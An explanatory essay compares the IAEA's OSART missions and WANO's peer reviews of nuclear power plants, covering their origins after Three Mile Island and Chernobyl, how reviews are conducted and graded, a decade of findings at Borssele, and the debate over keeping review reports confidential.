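# Nuclear safety peer reviews by invitation: WANO, the IAEA's OSART missions, and what they suggest for AI developers

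## What nuclear safety peer reviews are and how they began

A nuclear safety peer review is an examination of a nuclear power plant by people who do the same kind of work elsewhere. The plant, its owner or its government (the host) invites the reviewers, who stay for a few weeks and give advice that the host is free to ignore. Two organisations carry out most of these reviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in the United Nations system, sends Operational Safety Review Teams at the request of governments. These visits are called OSART missions. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a private body to which all commercial nuclear operators belong, and its members review one another's plants.

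Shin Kori 2, a South Korean reactor that started commercial operation in 2012, hosted an OSART mission in 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026), the South Korean government requested the 16-day visit, and the reviewers came from eight countries, including China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They told the plant to strengthen its industrial safety arrangements and its control of radioactive contamination. They also identified practices worth copying elsewhere, such as a virtual system in which field staff and control-room staff train together. A finding is a weakness that reviewers record. OSART teams call findings "recommendations" or "suggestions", and WANO calls them "areas for improvement". About 18 months to two years later, a smaller group usually returns to judge what the host has done about each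 finding.

Reviewers mostly look at how people run the plant. The IAEA brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* treats sound design and construction as prerequisites and focuses on what else safety depends on: management, procedures, competent staff, and a workforce that takes its safety duties seriously. The last of these is close to what the industry means by safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide whether an organisation puts safety first when that means giving something up. Safety also depends on the plant's design basis, the set of events, such as a flood of a given height, that it was built to withstand. A plant can have an excellent safety culture and a poor design basis, or the reverse, and an OSART mission is much better able to notice problems with the culture.

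### How a peer review differs from an inspection

Each country with nuclear plants has a regulator, the national authority that licenses them and can order them to shut down. Its inspectors can check without an invitation whether a plant is meeting the terms of its licence, and they have legal backing if it is not. An OSART team also assesses plants against a set of standards, the IAEA's published safety standards, but Washington's 1997 law review article, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, stresses that the team's purpose is to help states apply good practice, not to verify that they comply. Reviewers have sometimes advised that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without improvements, but the decision still rested with the state.

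The IAEA also runs compulsory inspections, which people easily confuse with its safety work. These safeguards inspections check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most are based on treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors check a state's records of its nuclear material, confirm inventories of fuel and read instruments that the agency has installed, so they might have no reason to report a badly maintained safety pump. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 such inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. There are about half a dozen OSART missions a year.

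Governments also review each other's nuclear safety, but they do it through written reports, without visiting plants. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in June 1994 and in force since October 1996, requires each party to keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power and to submit a national report on how it is meeting its obligations. The parties question one another about these reports at meetings held at least every three years. The IAEA points out in its brochure on the treaty that this lets countries without reactors examine the reports of countries that have them. The treaty had 98 parties by April 2026, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that the latest meeting took place in Vienna that month. Diplomats also call this process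 peer review, though the phrase does not appear in the treaty.

### From Three Mile Island to the first OSART mission

Proposals for much stronger international control are older than the nuclear power industry. In 1946 an American report recommended a supranational authority that would own and manage all dangerous atomic activities. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, turned the idea into a formal plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Governments set up the IAEA in 1957 with far weaker powers. Its safety standards were binding only on projects that it assisted or states that agreed to them.

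The IAEA did not use even the powers it had on paper. According to Washington, a 1960 document let the agency make agreements that allowed it to send safety inspectors to nuclear facilities. It made a few, but never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it revised the document and replaced "inspections" with "safety missions", which would generally go ahead only by invitation. The new rules still allowed missions on the agency's own initiative, but none had taken place by 1997, when Washington was writing.

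In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American industry responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), its own body for evaluating US plants. WANO later copied INPO's methods. The accident also exposed a gap in what the IAEA could offer. Its written guidelines helped countries that were just starting out with nuclear power, but Washington notes that they were of little use to countries with long experience. The agency began to collect reports of malfunctions from plants around the world, and in 1982 it created the OSART programme. The IAEA says the timing also reflected the fact that several new plants were coming into operation.

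The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. Shin Kori 2, which hosted the 2026 mission, stands on the same site. The programme then grew slowly, with 13 missions between 1983 and 1986. According to the IAEA's table of missions by country, the Philippines and Slovenia, then part of Yugoslavia, hosted teams in 1984, and Brazil, France and Pakistan followed in 1985. Apart from France, the countries with the largest nuclear programmes hosted no missions in these years. The United States first hosted one in 1987, Japan and the Soviet Union (at a plant in Ukraine) in 1988, and the United Kingdom in 1989.

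### Chernobyl and the founding of WANO

All four of those dates fall after April 1986, when a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. OSART missions had already been running for nearly three years, but the accident greatly increased demand for them. The IAEA carried out ten in 1987, close to the total for the previous four years, and before the end of the year it had 12 to 15 more requests for 1988.

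Peer reviews began partly out of fear of another accident and partly out of fear of public opposition. After Chernobyl, the Netherlands dropped its plans for two reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland renounced nuclear power. According to Washington, many in the industry concluded that opposition would keep stifling growth until governments could credibly assure the public of safety. Some hoped that international approval would make national regulation more credible. This motive is less flattering than concern for safety, and it leaves open whether a host wants to hear criticism or only to be approved.

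*Safety is everyone's business*, WANO's short history of itself, recalls that Chernobyl ended any illusion that operators could work solely within their own companies or countries, because an event at one plant affected every plant. This is the association's own account of its origins, but the commercial logic is easy to follow. A company that ran its reactors perfectly could still lose its business because of an accident at another company's plant, over which it had no authority. Leaders of the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow on 15 May 1989, during the Cold War, and founded WANO. Its declared mission was to raise safety and reliability through mutual support, exchange of information and the copying of best practice.

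WANO did other work before it began peer reviews. According to its timeline, an international team carried out the first one in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Hungary had already hosted its first OSART mission in 1988. From 1992, a plant could have both kinds of visit. Companies arrange WANO reviews among themselves, whereas an OSART mission begins with a letter from a government.

### Why governments took advice and refused inspectors

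In September 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, 51 countries signed two new conventions, on early warning of nuclear accidents and on emergency assistance, within hours of their approval. Only a few years earlier, governments had not been ready to accept binding rules on either subject. But these treaties deal with what a state does once something has gone wrong. Governments did not give international inspectors a right to enter and judge plants that were running normally, although they had already given inspectors a right of entry to check weapons material.

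National sovereignty was the first obstacle to international safety reviews. The IAEA's statute requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states, and in practice it goes where governments invite it and sees what they let it see. Governments had accepted safeguards because a bomb made from diverted material would clearly concern other countries. They regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter for national law and licensing, and until Three Mile Island few accidents had given them reason to think otherwise. Chernobyl weakened the factual basis for that view but did not end it. In September 2026, Iran's delegation told the IAEA's Board of Governors that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests exclusively with each State" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

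A more technical difficulty was that plants differ in type and age, and an old one may be unable to meet a modern standard at reasonable cost. Its operators can often make up for a design weakness by changing how they run the plant, so engineers tended to want each departure from the standard judged on its merits. Inspectors enforcing a uniform code have little room to do that, but an experienced visitor giving advice can, which helps to explain why the reviews concentrate on operation.

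Money was also a factor. Containment buildings and remote sites are expensive, and Washington judged that the Soviet Union cared far more about its energy shortage than about the chance of an accident. Governments could also argue against compulsory standards in good faith. States would only agree on the lowest common denominator, so an international code might be weaker than the best national ones, and critics of those national codes could cite it. This argument is stronger than the appeal to sovereignty because it would concern even a government that cared only about safety. But it is weaker against a right of entry than against a binding code, since inspectors could hold each plant to its own country's rules.

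The IAEA was not pressing very hard either. In its early years it worried that if it enforced safety measures and an accident followed, it would get some of the blame. It also had to promote nuclear energy, which expensive safety requirements make less attractive.

The dispute became open when states negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, which were exposed to their neighbours' reactors, mostly wanted mandatory controls with the IAEA in charge. Countries with large programmes, along with regulators and nuclear engineers, preferred a system of incentives, and the treaty largely follows their preference. It does oblige a state to shut a plant that it cannot make safe, but only "as soon as practically possible", a phrase the negotiators softened after some governments said they could not afford closures without compensation. States need not adopt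 the IAEA's standards. The drafters relied instead on each government's wish to look respectable to the others.

Peer review by invitation avoided most of these objections. It focuses on an installation rather than on the government responsible for it, and the reviewers are fellow engineers. The host also keeps every important decision, including whether to ask for a review. Acceptance still took time. Washington reports that many states were reluctant in the mid-1980s when the IAEA announced that it would expand its reviews. The weakness of the arrangement is that the plant most in need of a review can choose not to request one. Washington saw that publicity could make this worse, since a plant that expects a poor review to become known has a reason not to invite reviewers.

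### The size of the two programmes

WANO now covers practically the whole industry. It has more than 125 members, who operate more than 460 civil reactors.

OSART has grown more slowly than its early pace suggested. The IAEA (2013) counted 174 missions in the programme's first thirty years. By October 2021 there had been 211, at 118 plants in 37 states, along with 152 follow-up visits. The most recent official total appears to be 218 missions, still in 37 countries, given for 2023 in IAEA's *40 Years of OSART*. For the year to June 2025, IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists four missions to operating plants, one to a Chinese plant that had not yet started up, and six follow-up visits. IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* shows one more mission, to Novovoronezh in Russia in January 2025, which the annual report leaves out. The current pace of four to six missions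 a year is about half that of 1987. Extrapolating from it gives a total of between 230 and 240 at the end of 2026.

Countries also vary widely in how often they invite missions. In the IAEA's table, which runs to early 2021, France accounts for 32 missions, about 15 percent of the total. The United States, which had roughly twice as many reactors as France in the 1990s, had hosted nine. INPO was already evaluating American plants, which may be part of the reason. India had hosted one mission, in 2012.

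## How a review is carried out: manuals and published reports

### Before the team arrives

According to the IAEA, a government sends its letter requesting an OSART mission 18 to 24 months before the mission begins. About a year before the mission, the team leader and a deputy, both IAEA employees, spend two to four days at the plant. They agree with its managers on what the review will cover, how the team will report its results and whether the media will be involved. They also run a seminar on the review method for the staff who will work with the reviewers.

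Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, first joined a WANO team in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. Plants could choose whether to take part when WANO set up a pilot programme in 1991, but hosting reviews has since become a duty of membership. WANO reviews are therefore less voluntary than OSART missions. A company can negotiate the date of a WANO review and decide what to do about the findings, but it cannot keep refusing a review and still meet its obligations as a member.

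The host normally pays for an OSART mission. The plant, its owner or the regulator must formally commit to financing it, though the IAEA's technical cooperation fund can help some states. WANO relies more on donated labour. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) explains that reviewers received only their direct costs, so each review depended on the goodwill of the companies that released them. The paper is based on WANO's documents and meetings with its staff in Paris, which makes it a good source on how WANO meant its reviews to work but a weaker one on what happened at particular plants.

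At least a month before an OSART mission, the plant sends the team an advance information package in English. The package describes the plant's organisation, design and operating practices, and includes performance indicators, which are numbers that every plant reports in the same way. Kovynev's WANO team leader could expect a similar package about six months ahead. The plant also assesses its own practices against the standard the reviewers will use and lists the gaps it finds.

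This preparation often goes badly at new plants. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for companies about to start up a reactor, includes a survey with 29 responses, 21 from new units that had recently hosted WANO or OSART reviews and eight from team leaders from the two organisations. The self-assessments were too positive, and reviewers found problems that the plants should have found themselves. Some team leaders said that export-control and confidentiality rules had kept documents from them. The plants complained, among other things, that some reviewers had clearly not finished reading the package. Many of these hosts were new to peer review, so plants on their fourth or fifth review may well do better.

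In the same guideline, WANO advises new plants to form a preparation team about 18 months before the review, and it describes the desired outcome as a review with no safety-significant findings. Some plants have used earlier support visits as mock reviews. Preparation serves the programme's purpose when a plant fixes its weaknesses before the reviewers arrive, but a plant could also tidy up for the visit and then relax. Wahlström and colleagues noticed that some plants assessed themselves partly to reduce the number of observations the team would make, and they thought reviewers should judge how honest a self-assessment was. Reviewers have good reason to observe the plant directly, because that honesty is hard to judge from the paperwork alone.

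### The reviewers

The team that visited Shin Kori 2 in 2026 included specialists from China, the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. According to World Nuclear News, Juraj Rovny, who heads the IAEA's operational safety section, led the team. None of the reviewers could be South Korean, because the IAEA excludes nationals of the host country.

An OSART team has two IAEA leaders and up to 16 outside experts. Each expert needs at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five in a supervisory position. The experts change with every mission, and all must be able to work in English. Up to three observers can also join from plants that intend to host a mission later, which lets them see a review from the reviewers' side.

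WANO teams can be larger, with a leader and up to 25 members. The leader must have ten years' experience and have reached the level of plant manager or similar. Members need five years' experience and a post such as shift manager or head of department. WANO tries to include at least one reviewer from each of its regional centres. It also uses interpreters, but Kovynev still found language barriers a serious obstacle. Wahlström and colleagues thought interpreting made communication slow and cumbersome.

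The plant's own staff take part in the review. For each subject, such as maintenance or chemistry, the plant names a counterpart, often a senior manager, who answers questions and checks the reviewer's facts. Another senior employee sits in on the review team's meetings. WANO expects this person to challenge the reviewers when they seem to have misunderstood something, but without becoming defensive. This arrangement protects the plant from factual mistakes, but the reviewers also have to discuss their doubts about the plant in front of one of its managers, which could make them more cautious.

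### Two to three weeks on site

The IAEA's standard timetable for a mission covers three weeks, including travel and a day of training. The team meets the plant's management and the regulator, then tours the site in several groups, looking for anything that deserves a second visit. The reviewers then read procedures, interview staff and watch people work. They usually spend more than half of the review period in the field. On a typical day they start at eight in the morning, stop at four to write up their notes, and meet from five to six to compare what they have seen. The team leader tells the plant manager every day what the team is finding, so there should be few surprises at the final meeting. Physical security is outside the scope of an OSART mission, though the team can raise a security problem with the plant manager if it comes across one.

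WANO's reviewers spend at least ten working days on site, and Kovynev remembers the days as long. Two reviewers usually share a subject, but they often work apart to cover more. Reviewers mostly gather observations in the first week and try to work out their causes in the second. They also watch control-room crews on a simulator to see how operators handle situations that might not arise for years at a well-run plant.

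Kovynev writes that reviewers should act as partners rather than inspectors, but admits that nobody who likes their job enjoys having their performance reviewed. Everyone involved is relieved when a review ends.

### How an observation becomes a finding

Reviewers in both programmes build findings from small facts. Suppose one reviewer sees an unlabelled bottle in a chemical store, another sees an unofficial handwritten note stuck to a control panel, and a third sees a supervisor walk past a worker who has left off his gloves. None of these poses much threat to a reactor. The IAEA's reviewers group similar facts, look for the underlying problem and write it up as an "issue", taking comments from the plant and from each other as they do so. Here the issue might be that supervisors let poor practice pass. The plant might need years to change that, though it could label the bottle in a minute.

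Wahlström and colleagues describe WANO's process as bottom-up. At team meetings, other members ask "so what?" about each observation, and the reviewer who made it has to explain why it matters for safety. Reviewers must record facts, not opinions, and may not criticise individuals. WANO also asks plants not to discipline anyone on the basis of the reviewers' notes, because staff who feared punishment would stop talking to the next team.

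The team then sorts the surviving observations under fewer headings and compares them with WANO's written standard, the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Where the plant falls short, the team writes up an area for improvement, which Kovynev defines as a gap between the plant's performance and excellence that harms or could harm safety or reliability. The team must describe how widespread the problem is, what it could lead to and what is probably causing it. It also tells the managers why it thinks they had not already noticed or solved the problem.

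This method depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and their ideas of good work are mostly unwritten and come from their own plants. An experienced maintenance manager may notice something that no checklist would have included, but may also mistake an unfamiliar practice for a bad one. Wahlström and colleagues heard of reviewers with very strong opinions that came from the habits of their own country, and warned that a report would lose credibility if it included them. The mixed team helps here, because a practice that shocks one member may be routine for another.

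### Excellence, not compliance

WANO's *Performance Objectives* (2023) lists about fifty objectives, on subjects from safety culture and fire protection to reactor fuel and the conduct of company headquarters. They describe results and mostly don't specify how a plant should achieve them. Leaders, for instance, are expected to intervene to correct performance "at the earliest signs of decline". Each objective has more detailed criteria, which WANO leaves out of the public version. A plant can count as excellent in an area without meeting every criterion. Kovynev thought the full document read like a description of an ideal nuclear station.

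A reviewer who looks for excellence, rather than just compliance with the law and the licence, compares a plant with the best in the industry and records how far it falls short, even if it has broken no rule. INPO, whose methods WANO copied, said one of its guidelines was meant to "stretch the performance of even the best performing stations". Wahlström and colleagues report that OSART teams found room for improvement even at the best plants, and practices worth copying at the weaker ones. A list of findings is therefore poor evidence that a plant is dangerous.

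OSART teams must tie each recommendation or suggestion to a specific requirement in the IAEA's safety standards. According to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ — Borssele Nuclear Power Plant*, the report on a Dutch plant that hosted a mission in 2014, each review begins with the expectation that the plant already meets its own country's safety requirements. So most OSART findings should concern legal practices.

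A plant whose managers rarely leave their offices, for example, could satisfy every condition of its licence, since a licence is unlikely to dictate how managers spend their time. But one of the questions the IAEA gives its reviewers is how the plant ensures that managers are regularly in the field, where they can see the work and discuss it with the people doing it. The question refers to specific paragraphs of the IAEA's safety guides. If nothing ensures this, and the reviewers have also seen workers ignore the plant's own expectations, the team may have grounds for a finding.

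Recommendations, suggestions and good practices are the three main categories of conclusion in an OSART review. Teams make a recommendation when a plant's practice falls short of the IAEA's standards and needs to improve, and a suggestion when an acceptable practice could be made more effective. They usually write that the plant "should" act on a recommendation and "should consider" acting on a suggestion. A good practice is an outstanding and proven programme, activity or piece of equipment that other plants could copy. The team at Shin Kori 2 identified three good practices, including a mechanical process for handling used carbon filters that reduces manual work and the risk of contamination.

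### Reports, follow-up visits and grades

At the exit meeting of an OSART mission, the reviewers present their findings to the plant and the team leader hands over their detailed notes. The leader then writes the report. The plant and the regulator can comment on the draft before the IAEA sends the final version to the government. For Shin Kori 2, the final version was due within three months. Governments can stop the IAEA from publishing the report. A WANO team presents its main findings directly to the company's chief executive, who can find the money and staff to act on them, and WANO keeps the report confidential.

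An OSART follow-up visit lasts about a week and involves three to five people, usually including members of the original team. Before the visit, the plant writes an account of what it has done about each finding. The visitors check this account against documents, interviews and what they see on site, then give each finding one of three grades. "Issue resolved" means the plant has taken all the action needed to deal with the root cause. Fixing only the examples the team noticed, such as by labelling the unlabelled bottle, is not enough. "Satisfactory progress to date" means the plant has identified the root cause and its actions give the visitors high confidence of a solution within a reasonable time. "Insufficient progress to date" means the actions taken or planned do not support the conclusion that the issue will be resolved within a reasonable time.

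The middle grade is partly a forecast, because the team gives credit for a credible plan as well as for completed work. The standard procedure does not include another visit by the team to check whether the forecast was right.

WANO says it moved to a four-year cycle of reviews after the 2011 Fukushima accident, with a follow-up at the two-year point. WANO's *Overview of services* describes a model in which peer reviews assess each plant, continuous monitoring tracks its progress between visits, and WANO gives more help to the plants that need it most. OSART has no close equivalent to this model.

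The main differences between the two programmes are as follows.

| | OSART mission | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites | The host country's government | The operating company, which must host reviews as a member of WANO |
| Who reviews | Two IAEA leaders and up to 16 outside experts, none from the host country | A leader and up to 25 members, mostly from other operators |
| Standard used | The IAEA's published safety standards | WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria |
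| Usual scope | Ten areas of operation, with others on request | All operating units at the plant, by department and across departments |
| Names for findings | Recommendations and suggestions | Areas for improvement |
| Frequency | Whenever the government asks | About every four years |
| Follow-up visit | After about 18 months | After about two years |

Both organisations also review company headquarters and new plants that are about to start up. The programmes can overlap at a new plant, and WANO may narrow its review if an OSART team has just been there and the company shares the report.

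### A finding at Borssele

Borssele, a single-reactor plant in the Netherlands, hosted OSART missions in 2014 and 2023. The published record, including the follow-up visits, covers more than ten years, which is long enough to see what happened to a finding after the reviewers left.

The 2014 team spent 18 days there at the request of the Dutch regulator and made 21 recommendations and nine suggestions. One of its most significant findings was that workers and their line managers did not always take responsibility for protecting themselves and their teams from radiation. When people failed to follow the required practices, nobody held them to account. OSART missions typically find problems like this, which can exist even when the equipment and written rules are in order.

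EPZ, the company that runs Borssele, responded in a self-assessment for the first follow-up visit in December 2016. It had set up a programme to reduce radiation doses, trained its workers and improved how it assessed the risk of a dose before a job began. It reported that staff were more aware of the problem, that radiation levels in the controlled part of the plant had fallen, and that workers' collective dose during normal operation was lower. The falls in radiation levels and collective dose are measurable, so they are better evidence than the training, although the figures were the company's own.

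Radiation protection came up again at the next mission. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to the Borssele Nuclear Power Plant* covers a visit from 23 January to 9 February 2023 by a team from ten countries. The team wrote that the plant should strengthen its practices for controlling contamination, planning doses and looking after radioactive sources to fully meet the requirements of its own radiation protection programme. The use of "should" rather than "should consider" marks this as a recommendation.

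A follow-up team returned in May 2025. The IAEA lists a finding on radiological problems among those fully resolved, and says the plant had improved its arrangements for dealing promptly with improper behaviour and for correcting deficiencies in the field. This appears to be the same finding as in 2023, or at least the part about behaviour, although the wording differs. If so, its final grade was "issue resolved". The IAEA says no finding from the 2023 mission received the lowest grade.

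It had taken more than ten years, two missions and three follow-up visits to get that far. The 2014 finding was about responsibility and the 2023 one, written by a different team, was about particular practices, so together they don't prove that EPZ's first response failed. But they are close enough to suggest that the underlying habits were hard to change. Wahlström and colleagues had already remarked that observations tend to recur from one review to the next. One of their explanations was that a plant may have too many urgent tasks to attend to subtler problems. That fits Borssele quite well, since between 2014 and 2016 EPZ was also reorganising, carrying out the measures required after Fukushima and working through the results of its ten-yearly safety review.

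The 2014 team also found that staff did not consistently meet the plant's expectations and that managers did not reinforce them. EPZ attributed this partly to its structure. The chief executive, who held the operating licence, had no direct contact with nuclear operations, and two managers divided responsibility for operations and nuclear safety between them. By 2016 the chief executive had moved into an office at the plant, and a single plant manager was responsible for both. These changes can't be attributed entirely to the OSART mission, because one reorganisation was already under way when the team arrived and both top executives left soon afterwards. But EPZ said the mission had pointed to the cultural problems behind the individual findings.

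Progress may have been slowest on equipment. In 2016 EPZ reported that a WANO support mission had helped it draw up a plan for monitoring the health of the plant's systems. In 2025 the follow-up team saw satisfactory progress but wanted further work in areas including system health monitoring, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA conducts safety review at Borssele*.

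## Laws, rules and disclosures: who may see the findings

### WANO keeps reports among its members

The OSART reports on Borssele are public, so outsiders can follow the findings there over more than ten years. WANO also carried out a support mission at the plant, which outsiders know about because EPZ mentioned it in an OSART document.

In May 2002, Zack Pate, who ran INPO before becoming WANO's chairman, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that peer review results stay within the WANO community, except that a member may show its own results to its regulator (NRC transcript, *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators*, 2002). WANO did not require members to do this, but Pate thought forbidding it would be unwise. He believed that many members, perhaps most, shared their results, and that regulators who asked could generally see them. Those regulators had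 kept the reports confidential.

This exception applies only if a regulator asks for the report. Pate told the commissioners that regulators in some countries lacked independence or authority, without naming the countries. Such regulators are less likely to demand a report or act on one, so the exception probably helps least at the plants that most need outside scrutiny.

The same meeting shows how tightly WANO kept its knowledge. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, acknowledged that WANO's dealings with Russia were confidential, but asked about Russia's plans to extend the lives of its oldest reactors, which had worried Western governments for years. Pate, the chairman of WANO, whose teams had been inside Russian plants, replied that Russian operators had worked hard on safety since Chernobyl and that their pressurised water reactors seemed rugged, with plenty of margin. He said this was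 probably the limit of his real knowledge. Meserve then said he would not ask about the other main Russian type, the one that exploded at Chernobyl, so he learned little about the reactors that worried people most.

### OSART reports become public unless the government objects

The IAEA (2023) restricts access to the Technical Notes, the detailed notes that an OSART team leaves with the plant manager. The plant can hold a press conference on the last day of the mission, long before outsiders can read the official report.

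According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the mission's report is at first restricted to the IAEA, the company that runs the plant and the regulator. After 90 days the IAEA lifts the restriction unless the host country requests otherwise. Publication is therefore the default, and a company that wants its report kept secret has to persuade its government to object. The IAEA does not say that the government must give a reason, or that an objection ever expires. Since the final report can take three months to write, about six months may pass between the end of a mission and publication.

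If a government objects to a report's release, engineers at similar plants also can't look up its findings in the IAEA's database. The database holds mission results going back to 1991, and the IAEA shares it on request with people and organisations in the nuclear industry, but it adds a mission's findings only after lifting the restriction on the report. WANO's secrecy hinders other plants less. Wahlström and colleagues report that WANO collects lessons from its reviews in a more general internal report, which all its members can read.

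Many host countries and plants post OSART reports on their websites. In France, the regulator posted the report of a mission to Flamanville-3, a reactor still under construction when the team visited in July 2019. The European Nuclear Society's *IAEA Pre-OSART Report on Flamanville-3 Is Now Available* describes the conclusions as generally positive. A country has little reason to hide a positive report, so its publication is weak evidence of what the same country would do with a negative one.

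The IAEA's online calendar of missions gives a rough idea of how many recent reports are public. It offers downloads for missions to Tricastin in France (late 2022), Borssele (early 2023), and Beloyarsk in Russia and Bohunice in Slovakia (both November 2023). Copies of the calendar list no report for the missions to Temelín in the Czech Republic (September 2024) or Novovoronezh in Russia (January 2025). Reports are therefore public for four of these six missions, which are only some of the missions in the period. The two without reports are the most recent of the six, so either slow paperwork or objections could explain the gaps. Russia evidently doesn't object every time, since it released the Beloyarsk report.

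Older entries in the IAEA calendar also have gaps. For autumn 2003, it offers a report on Krško in Slovenia but none on Rivne in Ukraine. Ukraine may have objected, or the IAEA may never have uploaded the document. Follow-up visits, such as those to Kalinin and Belleville in 2023, often have no separate download. This doesn't indicate secrecy, because the team adds its follow-up conclusions to the original report. A download may also be shorter than the full report, since the IAEA says only that the main conclusions of released reports are available through the calendar.

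Under a third arrangement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review each other and publish a summary report after each meeting, which they adopt by consensus. Washington notes that the treaty protects personal data, commercial secrets and information about national security or the physical protection of nuclear material. The consensus rule probably matters more than these exceptions, because a country can resist any sentence that criticises it. Washington urged the parties to reach hard conclusions and name names.

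### The case for secrecy

Wahlström and colleagues consider confidentiality crucial to getting the full learning benefit from a peer review. The usual argument is that staff speak openly only if the findings cannot hurt them, that reviewers who hear open accounts find hazards they would otherwise miss, and that plants would stop inviting reviewers who published their reports. If all three claims are true, publication would better inform the public about the plants, but the plants would become less safe.

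Publication is only one of the reasons staff have to keep quiet. A technician who tells a reviewer that supervisors skip checks has more to fear from those supervisors than from the press, and the plant's managers see the findings whether or not they are published. WANO's safeguards against blaming or disciplining individuals address this danger, and they would work just as well if WANO published its reports.

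Keeping findings from the public mainly protects the company and its senior managers from possible hostile press coverage or political trouble. The managers' fears matter too, because they decide how much help the reviewers get. But protecting executives from embarrassment is a less sympathetic aim than protecting workers from retaliation, and people who defend confidentiality on the grounds that it helps staff speak openly can easily confuse the two aims.

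Regulators' access to reports is another problem for the premise that people speak openly only when findings cannot hurt them. A regulator can order a plant to shut, so managers have at least as much reason to fear it as to fear journalists. Yet NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said at the 2002 meeting that the agency saw INPO's reports through the resident inspectors it stations at plants, and that its programme managers could read them on visits. If the premise were true, this access should have made INPO's reviews useless, but Pate, who had run INPO, gave no hint that it had. A weaker claim, that people become more guarded as the audience grows, may well be true.

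Keeping the findings secret also doesn't guarantee that plant staff will be open with reviewers. Wahlström and colleagues observed that many people at host plants saw a WANO review as just an extra burden, and someone who wants the reviewers to leave has little reason to tell them about problems.

### What open speech adds

How much reviewers depend on staff speaking openly varies with the hazard. Reviewers can notice an unlabelled bottle or a worker without gloves on their own. But if engineers have stopped reporting a recurring fault because nobody ever repairs it, reviewers on a three-week visit would probably learn this only from one of the engineers. Such problems can be among the most serious at a plant, so the premise that open speech reveals more hazards is plausible, even though reviewers find many by direct observation.

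It is harder to show that people speak more openly when reviews are confidential. Wahlström and colleagues think OSART reports tend to be "quite diplomatic" because the results have so often reached the public, while WANO's confidentiality gives its reviews the potential to be more open and therefore more valuable for learning. They knew WANO's methods well. They also had little reason to be diplomatic themselves, since they marked their paper, which is now on a public website, as confidential to their research project's partners. But their claim about OSART is a general impression, and they did not compare what the two programmes had written about the same plant.

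A review can be franker than its official report. If an OSART team leader softens a sentence in the report, the plant manager may still know exactly what the team thought from the daily briefings and the Technical Notes. The people who lose information are mainly those who see only the report, such as residents near the plant and engineers in other countries. Polite wording in published reports is therefore a better reason to distrust them than to keep them secret.

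Some published reviews have been blunt, including the 2014 OSART report on Borssele. Wahlström and colleagues give stronger examples from outside the two programmes. After the emergency cooling system at Barsebäck had problems with its strainers in 1992, senior officials led reviews of Sweden's two major nuclear companies and published the reports. A review of all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in Canada led to several being shut down for extended periods, and the full text was published online.

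These examples show that reviewers can write harsh reports for the public, but the circumstances were unusual. The Swedish reviews followed an incident that was already public. None of the reviewers had to worry, as the IAEA does, about whether other countries would invite them next year. A later review of one of the Swedish companies, by a small international team, remained confidential.

Secrecy can also make reviewers lenient, because outsiders who never read a report can't notice that it was too kind. Two of the reasons Washington gave for expecting leniency in reviews between governments apply at least as much to operators. Reviewers may sympathise too much with the difficulties of running a plant, and they may hope for similar treatment when their own turn comes. A plant manager who reviews a foreign plant this year may host a team from that plant's company a few years later. However,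 Washington also feared that reviewers would tone down their public comments to avoid drawing attention to the dangers of nuclear energy, and confidentiality would remove that temptation.

The best test would be to compare a private review with a public one of the same plant at about the same time. An operator that has hosted both WANO and OSART teams could do this, but outsiders have only the OSART report. Without such a study, the closest substitute is advice that McGaffigan said he had received from someone at INPO. INPO rated American plants from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, and the NRC made its own assessments. When the two disagreed, the advice was to believe whichever was worse. For example, if the NRC was content but INPO had given the plant a 4, he should believe INPO.

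This is only an anecdote, but it came from inside the private system and implies that each body sometimes missed what the other saw. It also shows how secrecy harms the public, since people living near a plant can't follow the advice if they can see only one of the judgements. WANO gave outsiders even less to compare. Pate said it offered ratings only to members that wanted them, and that about a quarter of countries asked.

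### Whether hosts would stop inviting reviewers

France has hosted far more OSART missions than most countries, and reports on its plants at Penly, Tricastin and Flamanville have all become public. The Netherlands made the criticisms of its Borssele plant public and invited another team nine years later. Publication hasn't driven these hosts away. It may even attract some of them, since IAEA's *OSART Missions* advertises the programme as a way to support transparency and public confidence. Washington cites an earlier suspicion that some states want a clean bill of health more than they want the team's advice, and a clean bill of health is worth more if other people can see it.

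But the premise is about reluctant hosts, which France and the Netherlands are not. The government's right to object to publication is a sensible answer to Washington's worry about plants that expect a bad review, because nervous hosts can still have a mission without publishing the report. However, the reports most likely to remain secret are the ones outsiders would most like to read.

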